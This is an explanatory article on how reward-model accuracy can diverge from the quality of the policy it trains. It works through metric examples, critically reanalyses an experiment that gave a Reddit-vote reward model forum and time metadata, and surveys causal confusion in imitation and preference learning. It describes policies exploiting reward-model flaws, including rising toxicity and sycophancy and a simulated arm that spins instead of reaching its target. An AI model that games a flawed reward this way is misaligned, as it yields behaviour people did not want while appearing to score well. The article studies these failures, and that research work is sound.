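# Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse language model

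## Reward models, accuracy and training a policy

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a single number, how people will judge a piece of text. Developers use it to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more frequent. More accurate reward models seem to produce better language models on average, but several experiments have found the opposite. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) gave a reward model each comment's forum and posting time. The reward model then predicted readers' votes more accurately, but the language models trained with it did worse on most measures.

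The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model in the last step is called the policy. Since late 2024 developers have also added training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check tone, tact or most of what people mean by a helpful reply in this way, so training for those qualities still needs a reward model.

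### One prompt through the pipeline

Scott and Roberts's dataset holds roughly 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 communities on Reddit, a discussion site whose members vote comments up or down. In one training example, the author of a post complains that people carry the library of Alexandria in their pockets and remain uncurious. A commenter jokes that AI can now be curious on our behalf, and someone replies, "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning."

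The human judgement here is the vote count. Large communities hand out more votes than small ones, so the experimenters label a comment as rewarding if its score reaches at least 40% of the score of the comment it answers. The reply about distraction passes. (In the more usual arrangement, annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one.)

Scott and Roberts trained a small language model, a Llama with one billion parameters, as the reward model. It reads the post, the surrounding comments and a candidate reply, and outputs the probability that the reply is rewarding, which serves as the reward.

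The policy then trains on about 100,000 examples. For each one, it receives a conversation in the same format and writes a new reply, which no Reddit user has voted on. The reward model scores the reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy. One version of the experiment drew these examples from Reddit, and another drew them from ordinary chat prompts.

The last step is to test the trained policy without the reward model. Scott and Roberts tested their trained policies on benchmarks for humour, sentiment, toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Such results are called the policy's downstream performance. They stand in for the true reward, which is the quality people want, while the reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward.

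### Pairwise and pointwise reward models

Most reward models learn from comparisons, through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, learning that some prompts attract more approval than others doesn't reduce a pairwise reward model's loss.

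A pointwise reward model is a yes/no classifier. It is trained on individual responses, each labelled 1 or 0, and outputs the probability p that the label is 1. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. This method suits data such as Reddit votes because it needs no matched pairs, but the model can lower its loss by learning which prompts tend to get approved replies, regardless of what the replies contain.

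Classifiers can still be useful. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared them with Bradley-Terry models by having each choose the best of 500 responses, and the classifiers generally chose better ones. How much the difference between the two matters depends on what information the classifier has.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Suppose two pointwise reward models, P and Q, score six responses, three to each of two prompts. The numbers are invented.

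| Response | Did people approve? | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, reply 1 | yes | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Prompt A, reply 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Prompt A, reply 3 | no | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Prompt B, reply 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Prompt B, reply 2 | no | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Prompt B, reply 3 | no | 0.45 | 0.20 |

For single responses, *accuracy* is the share of correct yes/no predictions, counting a score above 0.5 as a yes. P gets three of six right (0.50) and Q gets five (0.83).

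*F1* measures only how well a model handles the yes cases. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted approvals that were real, and recall, the share of real approvals that the model found. Q predicts four approvals, including all three real ones, so its precision is 0.75, its recall 1 and its F1 0.86. P has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.40.

*AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen approved response scores above a randomly chosen disapproved one. Of the nine such pairs in the table, Q orders six correctly (0.67) and P orders five (0.56). A model that scored at random would get about 0.50. Scott and Roberts report an accuracy of 0.708, an F1 of 0.717 and an AUC of 0.750 on held-out Reddit comments for the reward model without forum and time.

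Q scores better than P on all three measures. But five of the nine pairs used to compute the AUC compare a reply to prompt A with a reply to prompt B, and a policy never has to choose between replies to different prompts. Of the four pairs that share a prompt, P orders all four correctly and Q only two, because Q gives its highest score to the one reply to prompt A that people disliked.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure in reward-model benchmarks, would reveal this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a given prompt as the proportion of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. By that measure, P scores 1.00 and Q scores 0.50. "Accuracy" can therefore refer to two quantities that rank the same two reward models in opposite orders, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which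 quantity was measured.

### How scores change a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's parameters. With the three replies to each prompt above, best-of-3 under P returns an approved reply to both prompts, while under Q it returns the disapproved reply to prompt A.

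Policy-gradient methods change the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares that score with the policy's expected score on the prompt. It then makes the response's tokens (words or fragments of words) more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Scott and Roberts used, trains an additional network to estimate the expected score. PPO also limits the size of each update. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved past a set band around 1 in the desired direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

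Many small steps can still carry a policy a long way from where it began. Most RLHF set-ups therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes responses from the new policy π, asks how much more probable each is under π than under the starting policy π₀, and averages the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(π‖π₀) = average over y from π of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

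The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely have given. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum, over all possible responses, of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With Z(x) as a normaliser, the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and the distribution π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence

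π_opt(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. If the starting policy gives the three replies to prompt A equal probability and β is 0.1, optimising on P's scores cuts the probability of the disapproved reply from 33% to 9%, while optimising on Q's scores raises it to 67%. Q does better than P on prompt B, but over both prompts the share of approved replies rises from 50% to 82% with P and only to 64% with Q, even though Q has the higher accuracy, F1 and AUC.

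Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt multiplies Z(x) and each reply's unnormalized probability by the same factor, which cancels. The optimal policy therefore depends on the rewards only through the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt.

The value of β determines how much those comparisons matter. Scott and Roberts set their KL coefficient to 0.5. If it acts as β does in the formula, a reply with a reward of 1 can gain at most a factor of e², about 7.4, in probability over a reply with a reward of 0, which is a fairly mild effect. As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, even if that score results from a mistake by the reward model. Training that goes too far in this direction leads to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The formula describes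 an optimum that PPO may never reach, because it works from samples and runs for a limited time.

### What accuracy leaves out, and why people use it

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trains for two reasons. The first is that accuracy is measured on a fixed set of already judged responses, whereas the policy produces new responses that change as training goes on. Razin and colleagues point out that during training the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts. If these differ much from the contents of a benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark may be misleading.

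The other gap would remain even if the data matched. Accuracy counts correct predictions, regardless of how the policy will use them. Misordering one pair in a hundred lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but if the worse response in that pair has the highest score of all, best-of-n will select it whenever it is among the samples. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, although Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's likely responses nearly equal scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already noted that developers fit the reward to one objective and use it for another, so the resulting policy may be worse than it could have been.

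Accuracy still became the standard measure, mostly for practical reasons. The direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and see how good the policy is, but this takes a training run for every candidate. As Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a bad result also doesn't show whether the reward model or the optimisation is at fault. The test also requires the true reward, which nobody can write down for human approval, so Wen and colleagues had to use a second reward model in its place in their own experiments. To measure accuracy, a developer holds back some of the human judgements, scores each response once and counts how often the scores agree with the judgements. This saves less computing time for small models than for large ones. Scott and Roberts, for example, needed 20 hours of GPU time for all their experiments with small models.

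A better argument for using accuracy is that if a reward model orders pairs of responses correctly, raising its score will probably raise the true reward as well. Razin and colleagues call accuracy a natural yardstick for this reason. Wen and colleagues found a positive but weak relation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Policies differed widely even when their reward models were about equally accurate. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) remarked that few alignment studies had reported any measure of their reward models' performance.

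## The Reddit experiment: a reward model with and without metadata

Scott and Roberts built two versions of their Reddit reward model. One receives only the candidate reply and its context (the post and the surrounding comments). The other also receives metadata: the name of the subreddit (Reddit's term for a forum) and the date and time of posting. The version with metadata predicted votes better. But when Scott and Roberts used it to train two language models, one came out clearly worse than it had with the text-only version, and the other gave mixed results.

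### Votes as labels

The comments come from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. Scott and Roberts removed explicit material, entries without text and comments in languages other than English, and kept only posts with several substantive replies. They then rewrote each thread as a chat, with the post as the user's prompt, the parent comments as earlier turns and the candidate reply as the answer. For the text-only version, they removed forum names, times and authors because they suspected a reward model could use these to predict votes without relying on the content of the reply.

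A comment's votes depend on more than its quality. Reddit displays highly upvoted comments more prominently and hides those with negative scores, as *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Each subreddit also sets its own rules of conduct.

Scott and Roberts set the threshold at 40% of the parent comment's score to adjust for community size, but this may replace one bias with another. Reddit starts every comment at one point, so a reply that nobody else votes on passes whenever its parent has one or two points, since 40% of two is 0.8. Under a parent with 1,000 points, a reply needs 400. Many replies in quiet forums may therefore count as rewarding by default. Scott and Roberts don't report the share of rewarding replies in each forum, but if it varies in this way, the forum's name would help a model predict the label without helping it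 choose between two replies in the same forum.

To make the reward model, they added a small classification network to the one-billion-parameter Llama and trained the whole model on about 360,000 comments, 90% of the data. They had reason to expect metadata to improve its predictions, because timestamps and users' posting histories were highly influential in a system that Zayats and Ostendorf (2017) built to predict how popular comments would become within one subreddit.

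### Six policies trained on the text-only version

Before they tried metadata, Scott and Roberts used the text-only reward model to train six policies: Falcon models with one and seven billion parameters, Pythia models with 70 million, one billion and 6.9 billion, and a Llama with eight billion. They left out the one-billion Llama because they had built the reward model from it and expected it to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. They trained each policy with PPO twice, once on UltraChat (a collection of ordinary chat conversations) and once on Reddit threads, in batches of ten examples.

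With the chat prompts, scores on a humour-recognition test rose for all six policies, though only by 0.001 to 0.016. For every policy except the Llama, sentiment classification improved and both toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right) fell. With Reddit prompts, the humour gains were mostly larger, but toxicity rose for three policies and fell for three. The text-only reward model had evidently learned something that carried over to text unlike Reddit's.

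Training on chat prompts also made all six policies worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Falcon-1B fell from −23.3 to −34.6 and Pythia-1B from −23.2 to −37.4, where higher is better. These policies had trained on no Reddit text, and their reward model had no metadata. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with truthfulness, because votes favour replies that people like, including false ones.

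They considered another explanation, that PPO had made the policies forget what they knew. They argued against it because scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.010. That argument works for the Falcon and Llama models but is weak for the Pythia models, which scored between 0.198 and 0.248 before training. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 0.25, so the Pythia models had little measurable knowledge to lose.

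The abstract of *KARMA* goes further and claims that factuality fell in every condition, but the results with Reddit prompts contradict this. Both Falcon models and the Llama got worse on TruthfulQA, while all three Pythia models improved. Two of the Pythia models, with 70 million and one billion parameters, finished with nearly identical scores of −5.435 and −5.436, which is odd given how much they differ in size.

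So the text-only reward model is not a gold standard, but it is a useful comparison because its inputs differ from the other version's and the policies trained with it improved on several tests unrelated to Reddit. These results have not been independently confirmed. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, reported better humour and engagement from a similar method, along with shifts in toxicity and bias. However, *KARMA* describes that earlier paper as offering no empirical evaluation, so it is hard to count as a replication.

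### Adding the forum and the time

With metadata, the reward model's F1 rose from 0.7166 to 0.7521 and its AUC from 0.7497 to 0.772. Scott and Roberts don't give an accuracy figure for this version, but they report that accuracy, F1 and AUC all improved by roughly 3–4%. The gain in AUC means that the model correctly orders about two more pairs in every hundred.

They then trained Falcon-1B and Pythia-1B on it. The table gives all the results they report for this comparison. Higher is better for humour, and lower is better for the other measures.

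| Policy | Test | Before training | Text-only reward | Reward with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | Humour | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon-1B | Stereotype bias | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon-1B | Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon-1B | Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia-1B | Humour | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-1B | Stereotype bias | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
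| Pythia-1B | Toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 (sign doubtful) |
| Pythia-1B | Sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

The Falcon-1B results support the claim. Training with the metadata reward model gave worse results than training with the text-only one on all four tests, and it left the policy worse than before training on humour, toxicity and sycophancy. The most striking change was in toxicity, which rose from 0.058 to 0.100.

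With Pythia-1B, the metadata version scored worse on humour and bias but had the best toxicity and sycophancy scores of the three. Its toxicity score is the lowest with or without its minus sign, which is probably an error because every other toxicity score in the paper is positive. The abstract's claim that the text-only reward model gave "substantially better downstream performance" fits Falcon-1B but overstates the result for Pythia-1B.

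The humour scores are weak evidence about either policy. They are all within 0.014 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing on a yes/no test with equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes. Falcon-1B scored 0.007 below its starting point. If the two results were independent, a test would need roughly 39,000 items to distinguish a gap of that size from sampling noise.

The bias scores are also hard to interpret. They compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, and Scott and Roberts treat a more negative score as better. If the score is a plain difference in log-likelihood, an even-handed model would score zero, and a large negative score would mean a strong bias toward the counterpart. Toxicity and sycophancy are therefore the clearest evidence, but the two policies' results disagree on both.

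Scott and Roberts also write that the metadata version increased the variance of Falcon's behaviour, but they give only one figure per test and no measure of spread. Without repeated runs from different random seeds, nobody can tell how much of the gap between two policies comes from the reward model and how much from chance. Scott and Roberts report no TruthfulQA, MMLU or sentiment results for the metadata version.

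The paper also does not state which prompts the metadata run used. The text-only column repeats the results of the run on chat prompts. If the metadata run used Reddit threads, the table compares policies that differ in both reward model and prompts, and the fairer comparison is with the text-only run on Reddit. In that run, Falcon-1B scored 0.527 on humour, −0.203 on bias, 0.070 on toxicity and 0.182 on sycophancy. The metadata version still scores worse on every measure except bias. For Pythia-1B, the text-only run on Reddit gave 0.501, −0.321, 0.037 and 0.003, so the metadata version does better and worse on the same measures as before.

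The metadata version therefore still does worse for Falcon-1B, despite the uncertainty about prompts. But these measurements are sensitive to the prompts. With the text-only reward model, changing them lowered Falcon-1B's sycophancy from 0.383 to 0.182, about as much as adding metadata raised it.

### Why knowing the forum can raise accuracy without helping the policy

Scott and Roberts offer shortcut learning as an explanation but ran no experiment to test it. The mechanisms below are also inferences, based on how training uses the reward, and *KARMA* tests none of them.

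Suppose there are two forums of equal size. In the first, 80% of comments count as rewarding, and in the second, 20% do. A reward model that receives only the forum's name outputs 0.8 for every comment in the first forum and 0.2 for every comment in the second. It therefore predicts "yes" for the first forum and "no" for the second, and is right 80% of the time.

Its AUC is also 0.80. To see this, draw one rewarding and one unrewarding comment at random:

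- With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the rewarding comment comes from the generous forum and the unrewarding one from the strict forum. The model orders them correctly.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, it is the other way round, and the model orders them wrongly.
- In the remaining 0.32 of cases both come from the same forum and have equal scores. AUC counts a tie as half, which adds 0.16.

The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. This model has higher accuracy and AUC than both of Scott and Roberts's reward models, but it gives every reply to a post the same score, so using it for best-of-n is equivalent to picking a reply at random.

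The same thing happens in training with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward is s(x, y) + g(x), where s depends on the reply and g depends only on the prompt and its metadata. Since g(x) adds the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt, it cancels in the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that any two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. For the forum-only model, s is zero, so the optimal policy is the one that training started from.

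A pairwise reward model would have had no reason to learn g(x), but *KARMA* used a pointwise classifier, which does.

Fairly small differences between forums in the share of rewarding comments could account for the gain in *KARMA*. Suppose that the text-only scores of rewarding and unrewarding comments follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.75, and that the forum adds evidence unrelated to the text. If 61% of comments count as rewarding in half of the forums and 39% in the other half, combining the two sources of evidence raises the AUC to about 0.772. The whole improvement could therefore come from information that has no effect on the optimal policy. This calculation rests on simple assumptions and shows only that the explanation is possible.

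The time of posting can improve even the ranking of replies to a single comment if the timestamp is the reply's own, because the earlier reply has had longer to collect votes. But this doesn't help a policy either, because it has no control over when its reply appears. All its replies to one prompt would carry the same time, and the reward model could tell them apart only by their text.

### How metadata could do harm

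If the effect of metadata cancels out between replies to the same prompt, adding metadata should make no difference to the trained policy. But Falcon-1B did worse after training with the metadata reward model than with the text-only one, and on three tests it did worse than before training. Unless this was chance, the metadata must have changed how the reward model scores replies to the same prompt relative to each other.

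Scott and Roberts attribute the result to shortcut learning, a term from Geirhos and colleagues (2020). A model learns a shortcut when it does well on familiar data by relying on surface features instead of the concept its designers intended. On this account, the forum and the time predict votes so well that the reward model can largely ignore tone, relevance and humour. It then scores better on Reddit but learns less that applies elsewhere.

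Metadata can mislead a reward model without giving the policy anything to exploit. This is unusual for causal confusion, where a model relies on a feature that accompanies approval without causing it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases connected with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A policy can raise its reward by producing responses with more of these features, but not by moving to a friendlier forum.

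For the shortcut account to explain harm, the reward model must have learned the text cues less well. This could plausibly happen because the size of each correction during training depends on the prediction error. A classifier that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.5 on every comment. Once it has learned to use the forum in the example above, its error is 0.2 on four comments in five and 0.8 on the fifth, an average of 0.32. Text cues therefore get about a third less correction. With enough training, the classifier should still learn them because they reduce its loss. The argument therefore depends on training being short or the model being small.

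Metadata could also have the opposite effect. Without the forum's name, a classifier may reward words that merely indicate a forum where replies tend to score high, such as the name of a game its members discuss. Giving it the forum's name makes this less likely. One could test which effect is larger by setting the metadata to the same value for all replies to a comment and checking how well each reward model ranks them. If the model trained with metadata ranks them worse, it has learned less from the text. One could also train a classifier on metadata alone. If its AUC came close to 0.772, the reward model with metadata could have reached that score while largely ignoring the text.

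Scott and Roberts also claim that forum and time "carry no generalizable pragmatic signal", where pragmatic means how well a reply fits its social setting. That seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own remark, a few paragraphs earlier, that these features give information about conversational norms and what an audience expects. A sarcastic reply may do well in a forum for jokes and badly in one for bereaved people. A reward model that is given the forum can learn this difference, which makes it better at judging replies on Reddit. The reward then has a third part, besides s and g, that depends on the forum and the reply together and doesn't cancel.

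Such knowledge could do harm when the metadata is missing. UltraChat conversations have no subreddit or posting time. If the metadata run used them, something had to fill those fields, and Scott and Roberts don't say what. A blank field would be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A made-up forum name would lead the reward model to apply that forum's standards, so it might score ordinary chat as if it came from a forum for insults. Either could explain higher toxicity. One could test this by training the same policy on Reddit threads with their true metadata, on the same threads with blank fields, and on chat prompts with several different forum names. If the harm appeared only with blank or invented fields, the metadata itself would not be the cause.

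Another possible cause is that the reward is a probability. The cancellation above holds for a term added to the reward, but a classifier adds up its evidence in logits, log(p / (1 − p)), and then converts the sum to a probability p. When p is near 0 or 1, large differences in evidence become small differences in reward.

Suppose one reply is better than another by 0.5 logits. If the weaker reply has a probability of 0.50, the stronger one has 0.62, a gain of 0.12. If a generous forum has already raised the weaker reply to 0.90, the stronger one has 0.94, a gain of 0.04. With the KL coefficient β at 0.5, the value Scott and Roberts used, the optimal policy raises the odds of the better reply by about 28% in the first case and 8% in the second. If the reward were the logit instead of the probability, the odds would rise by a factor of about 2.7 in both cases.

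*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes the same saturation in a method that rewards a response by its probability of beating a reference answer. PPO's corrections shrink as the probability nears its limit, which the paper presents as a safeguard because it weakens the incentive to exploit flaws in the reward. In *KARMA*, saturation would slow learning on prompts from very generous or very strict forums, where reward variance would be low. Saturation alone would leave a policy close to its starting point, so it can't explain a rise in toxicity above the starting level. Comparing a policy trained on the probability with one trained on the logit would measure the effect of saturation.

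PPO itself may add a further problem. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that two equivalent reward functions, which share an optimal policy, can lead PPO to make different updates. This happens because PPO uses an extra network to estimate the expected score for each prompt. If the reward for every reply to a prompt rises by some amount, the network's estimate must rise by the same amount before the policy's updates return to what they were.

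If this network begins with an estimate of 0.5 for all prompts, while replies earn about 0.8 in the generous forum and 0.2 in the strict one, PPO at first makes nearly every reply it samples for the generous forum more likely, good or bad, and nearly every reply for the strict forum less likely. Over very many samples these changes average out, but in batches of ten they add a lot of noise. The noise fades as the network learns each forum's typical reward. Without the metadata, it can learn this only to the extent that the text reveals the forum. Scott and Roberts write that they gave the policy its conversations in the same format as the reward model, but don't mention whether this included metadata in the second experiment.

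Wu and colleagues compare two replies to the same prompt and use only the difference in reward, which removes any prompt-level term. In their question-answering tests, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of a PPO-trained policy 57% of the time. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of prompt-level terms. A simple test for *KARMA* would be to sample several replies per prompt, subtract their average reward from each one's reward, and see whether Falcon-1B still deteriorates.

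All these tests need several random seeds and more than two policies. They also need a control in which the reward model receives forum names and times shuffled across posts. If a policy trained with that reward model also got worse, the cause would be the changed input format or chance, not the content of the metadata.

### AUC within a prompt

The reward model can also be checked without training a policy, which takes less compute. The AUC that Scott and Roberts report is pooled across all the comments, and almost all the comparisons it uses are between replies to different posts. The dataset has about five comments per post, so among 40,000 held-out comments (a tenth of the data), at most about one pair in 10,000 would share a post. A reward model could get much better at ranking replies to the same post, or lose the ability entirely, and the pooled AUC would barely change.

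The alternative is to compute an AUC for each prompt, using only the replies to that prompt, and then average the results. The forum-only model in the example drops from 0.80 to 0.50, which is chance level. In the previous section's six-response example, P scores higher than Q on this measure, as it did on pairwise accuracy.

Researchers on recommender systems adopted this measure after a similar problem. Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, shows each visitor a few advertisements from about four hundred candidates, which it ranks by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted probability of a click. Some people click far more than others. A model can achieve a high pooled AUC by using visitors' identities to predict who clicks often, but this doesn't help it choose which advertisement to show a given person. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues,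 2017) reports that a model with a better AUC on test data could perform worse in production. The paper introduces a grouped AUC, which averages the AUC within groups and leaves out any group that has only clicks or only non-clicks, since AUC compares one with the other.

The measure is now routine in that field. *Decoupled Multimodal Fusion for User Interest Modeling in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2025) describes it as more relevant to online performance than the ordinary AUC and computes it as

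GAUC = Σ c_u · AUC_u / Σ c_u,

where AUC_u is the AUC for user u and c_u is the number of items shown to that user. *SAILRec* (2026) reports the pooled figure next to a grouped one that gives every user equal weight. For a reward model, the group would be the prompt, and equal weights make sense if the policy trains on each prompt equally often.

Reports need to state which version of AUC they use. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared software libraries and found AUC values ranging from 0.283 to 0.858, depending on whether a library pooled the data, how it weighted users and whether it cut each list short. Two of the libraries called the grouped measure simply "AUC".

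Machine translation is a closer parallel to reward modelling, because its metrics also score several texts written in response to the same input. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes between correlating a metric's scores with human ratings across all translations at once and correlating them separately for each source sentence. The choice has large effects. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), the metrics' agreement with human judges dropped to low to fair when only translations of the same sentence were compared. The paper suggests that the training method may be responsible, because most of these metrics learn to predict the quality of one translation at a time, much as a pointwise reward model learns from one reply at a time.

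The organisers of a 2024 competition for translation metrics included the equivalent of a forum-only reward model. As *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains, one of their "sentinel" metrics scores a translation from the source sentence alone. It can learn which sentences are hard to translate, but it can't tell a good translation of a sentence from a bad one. A sound evaluation method should therefore rank it near the bottom, and one that doesn't is giving credit for knowledge of the input. A metadata-only classifier could be used to test evaluations of reward models in the same way.

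Scott and Roberts have released their data and models, so others could run this check. Holding out whole posts would provide about 8,000 posts with about five comments each. The check should compare replies to the same parent comment, which share the same 40% threshold, and replies posted at nearly the same time, so that the reward models can't rank them by timestamp. If the two reward models scored equally well on such pairs, the extra 0.022 of AUC would reflect knowledge about forums and times, and missing metadata, saturation, PPO or chance would have to explain Falcon-1B's decline. If the model with metadata scored lower, that would be evidence for shortcut learning.

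## Features that predict preference without causing it

Although a policy can't change the forum or the time of posting, it can change other features that correlate with approval, such as a reply's length, number of paragraphs and cheerful tone. If a reward model has learned to favour one of these, training will produce more of it, even when people don't want more.

The clearest demonstrations come from simulated robots and cars. A simulator contains a formula for the true reward, so experimenters can measure exactly how far a policy falls short. For language models, most of the evidence concerns answer length.

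### More information and a worse driver

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, without any reward model. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive this way. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well because the light is already on in most frames that show braking. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so a pedestrian in front of the car does not make it brake. It therefore drives worse than the second network, even though it receives more information.

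"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" shows that extra information can help a policy predict an expert's actions but make it perform worse. The experiments added the expert's previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the policy trained with the number had a lower error on held-out expert actions than the policy trained without it, but scored worse when it played.

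*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading feature to these simplified environments by hand. Driving data can contain one naturally, because a car's recent path shows what the driver has just done, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where a network that received the recent path had a validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834, against 0.989 for a network without it. Yet the network with the recent path covered only 54% of the distance, with 2.94 interventions instead of 1.30 and 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. The collision counts varied a great deal, but this network did worse on all three driving measures.

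In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot policy succeeded only 2% of the time when it received everything it could observe. This more recent result is harder to interpret because the paper gives two possible causes, irrelevant information and too little training on complete observations.

Recordings alone can't show whether the light causes the braking, because the two always occur together. To find out, one has to switch the light on and see whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues apply this principle. They train a single policy on many random subsets of the input features, then find the right subset either by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the policy act and recording how well it does.

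### Robots trained on preferences

A further risk of training on a reward model is that it moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward model overrates. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

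For each task, the researchers recorded runs of an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. In any pair of runs, the one with the higher true reward counted as preferred. The 52,326 comparisons came from pairing only 324 runs in every possible way, so the data were less varied than that number suggests. The researchers fitted a small neural network to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained some policies on its scores and others on the true reward as a baseline.

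| Task | Reward model's pairwise test accuracy | Success rate, trained on the reward model | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the reward model scored higher under that model than the policy trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation can't explain these failures. In Reacher, the policy trained on the reward model scored 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, but its true reward was −42.7, compared with −5.6.

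The Reacher policy had learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force applied at the joints. In the recorded runs, though, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this weight adds 0.01 to the score for each unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 10 units, the weight adds at most 0.1 to the difference between two runs' scores and rarely changes which run scores higher. But a policy that spins at 1,000 units gains 10 points, which may be more than it could earn by reaching the target.

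The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The reward model used a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but had learned the wrong function of it. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward improves as |d| shrinks, but the reward model had learned that a smaller d is better. Both rules rank a spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth above one 20 cm in front. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, so the rules almost always agreed on the test pairs too. A spoon 30 cm behind the mouth has a d of −30, which is the worst of the three positions under the true rule but the best under the learned one.

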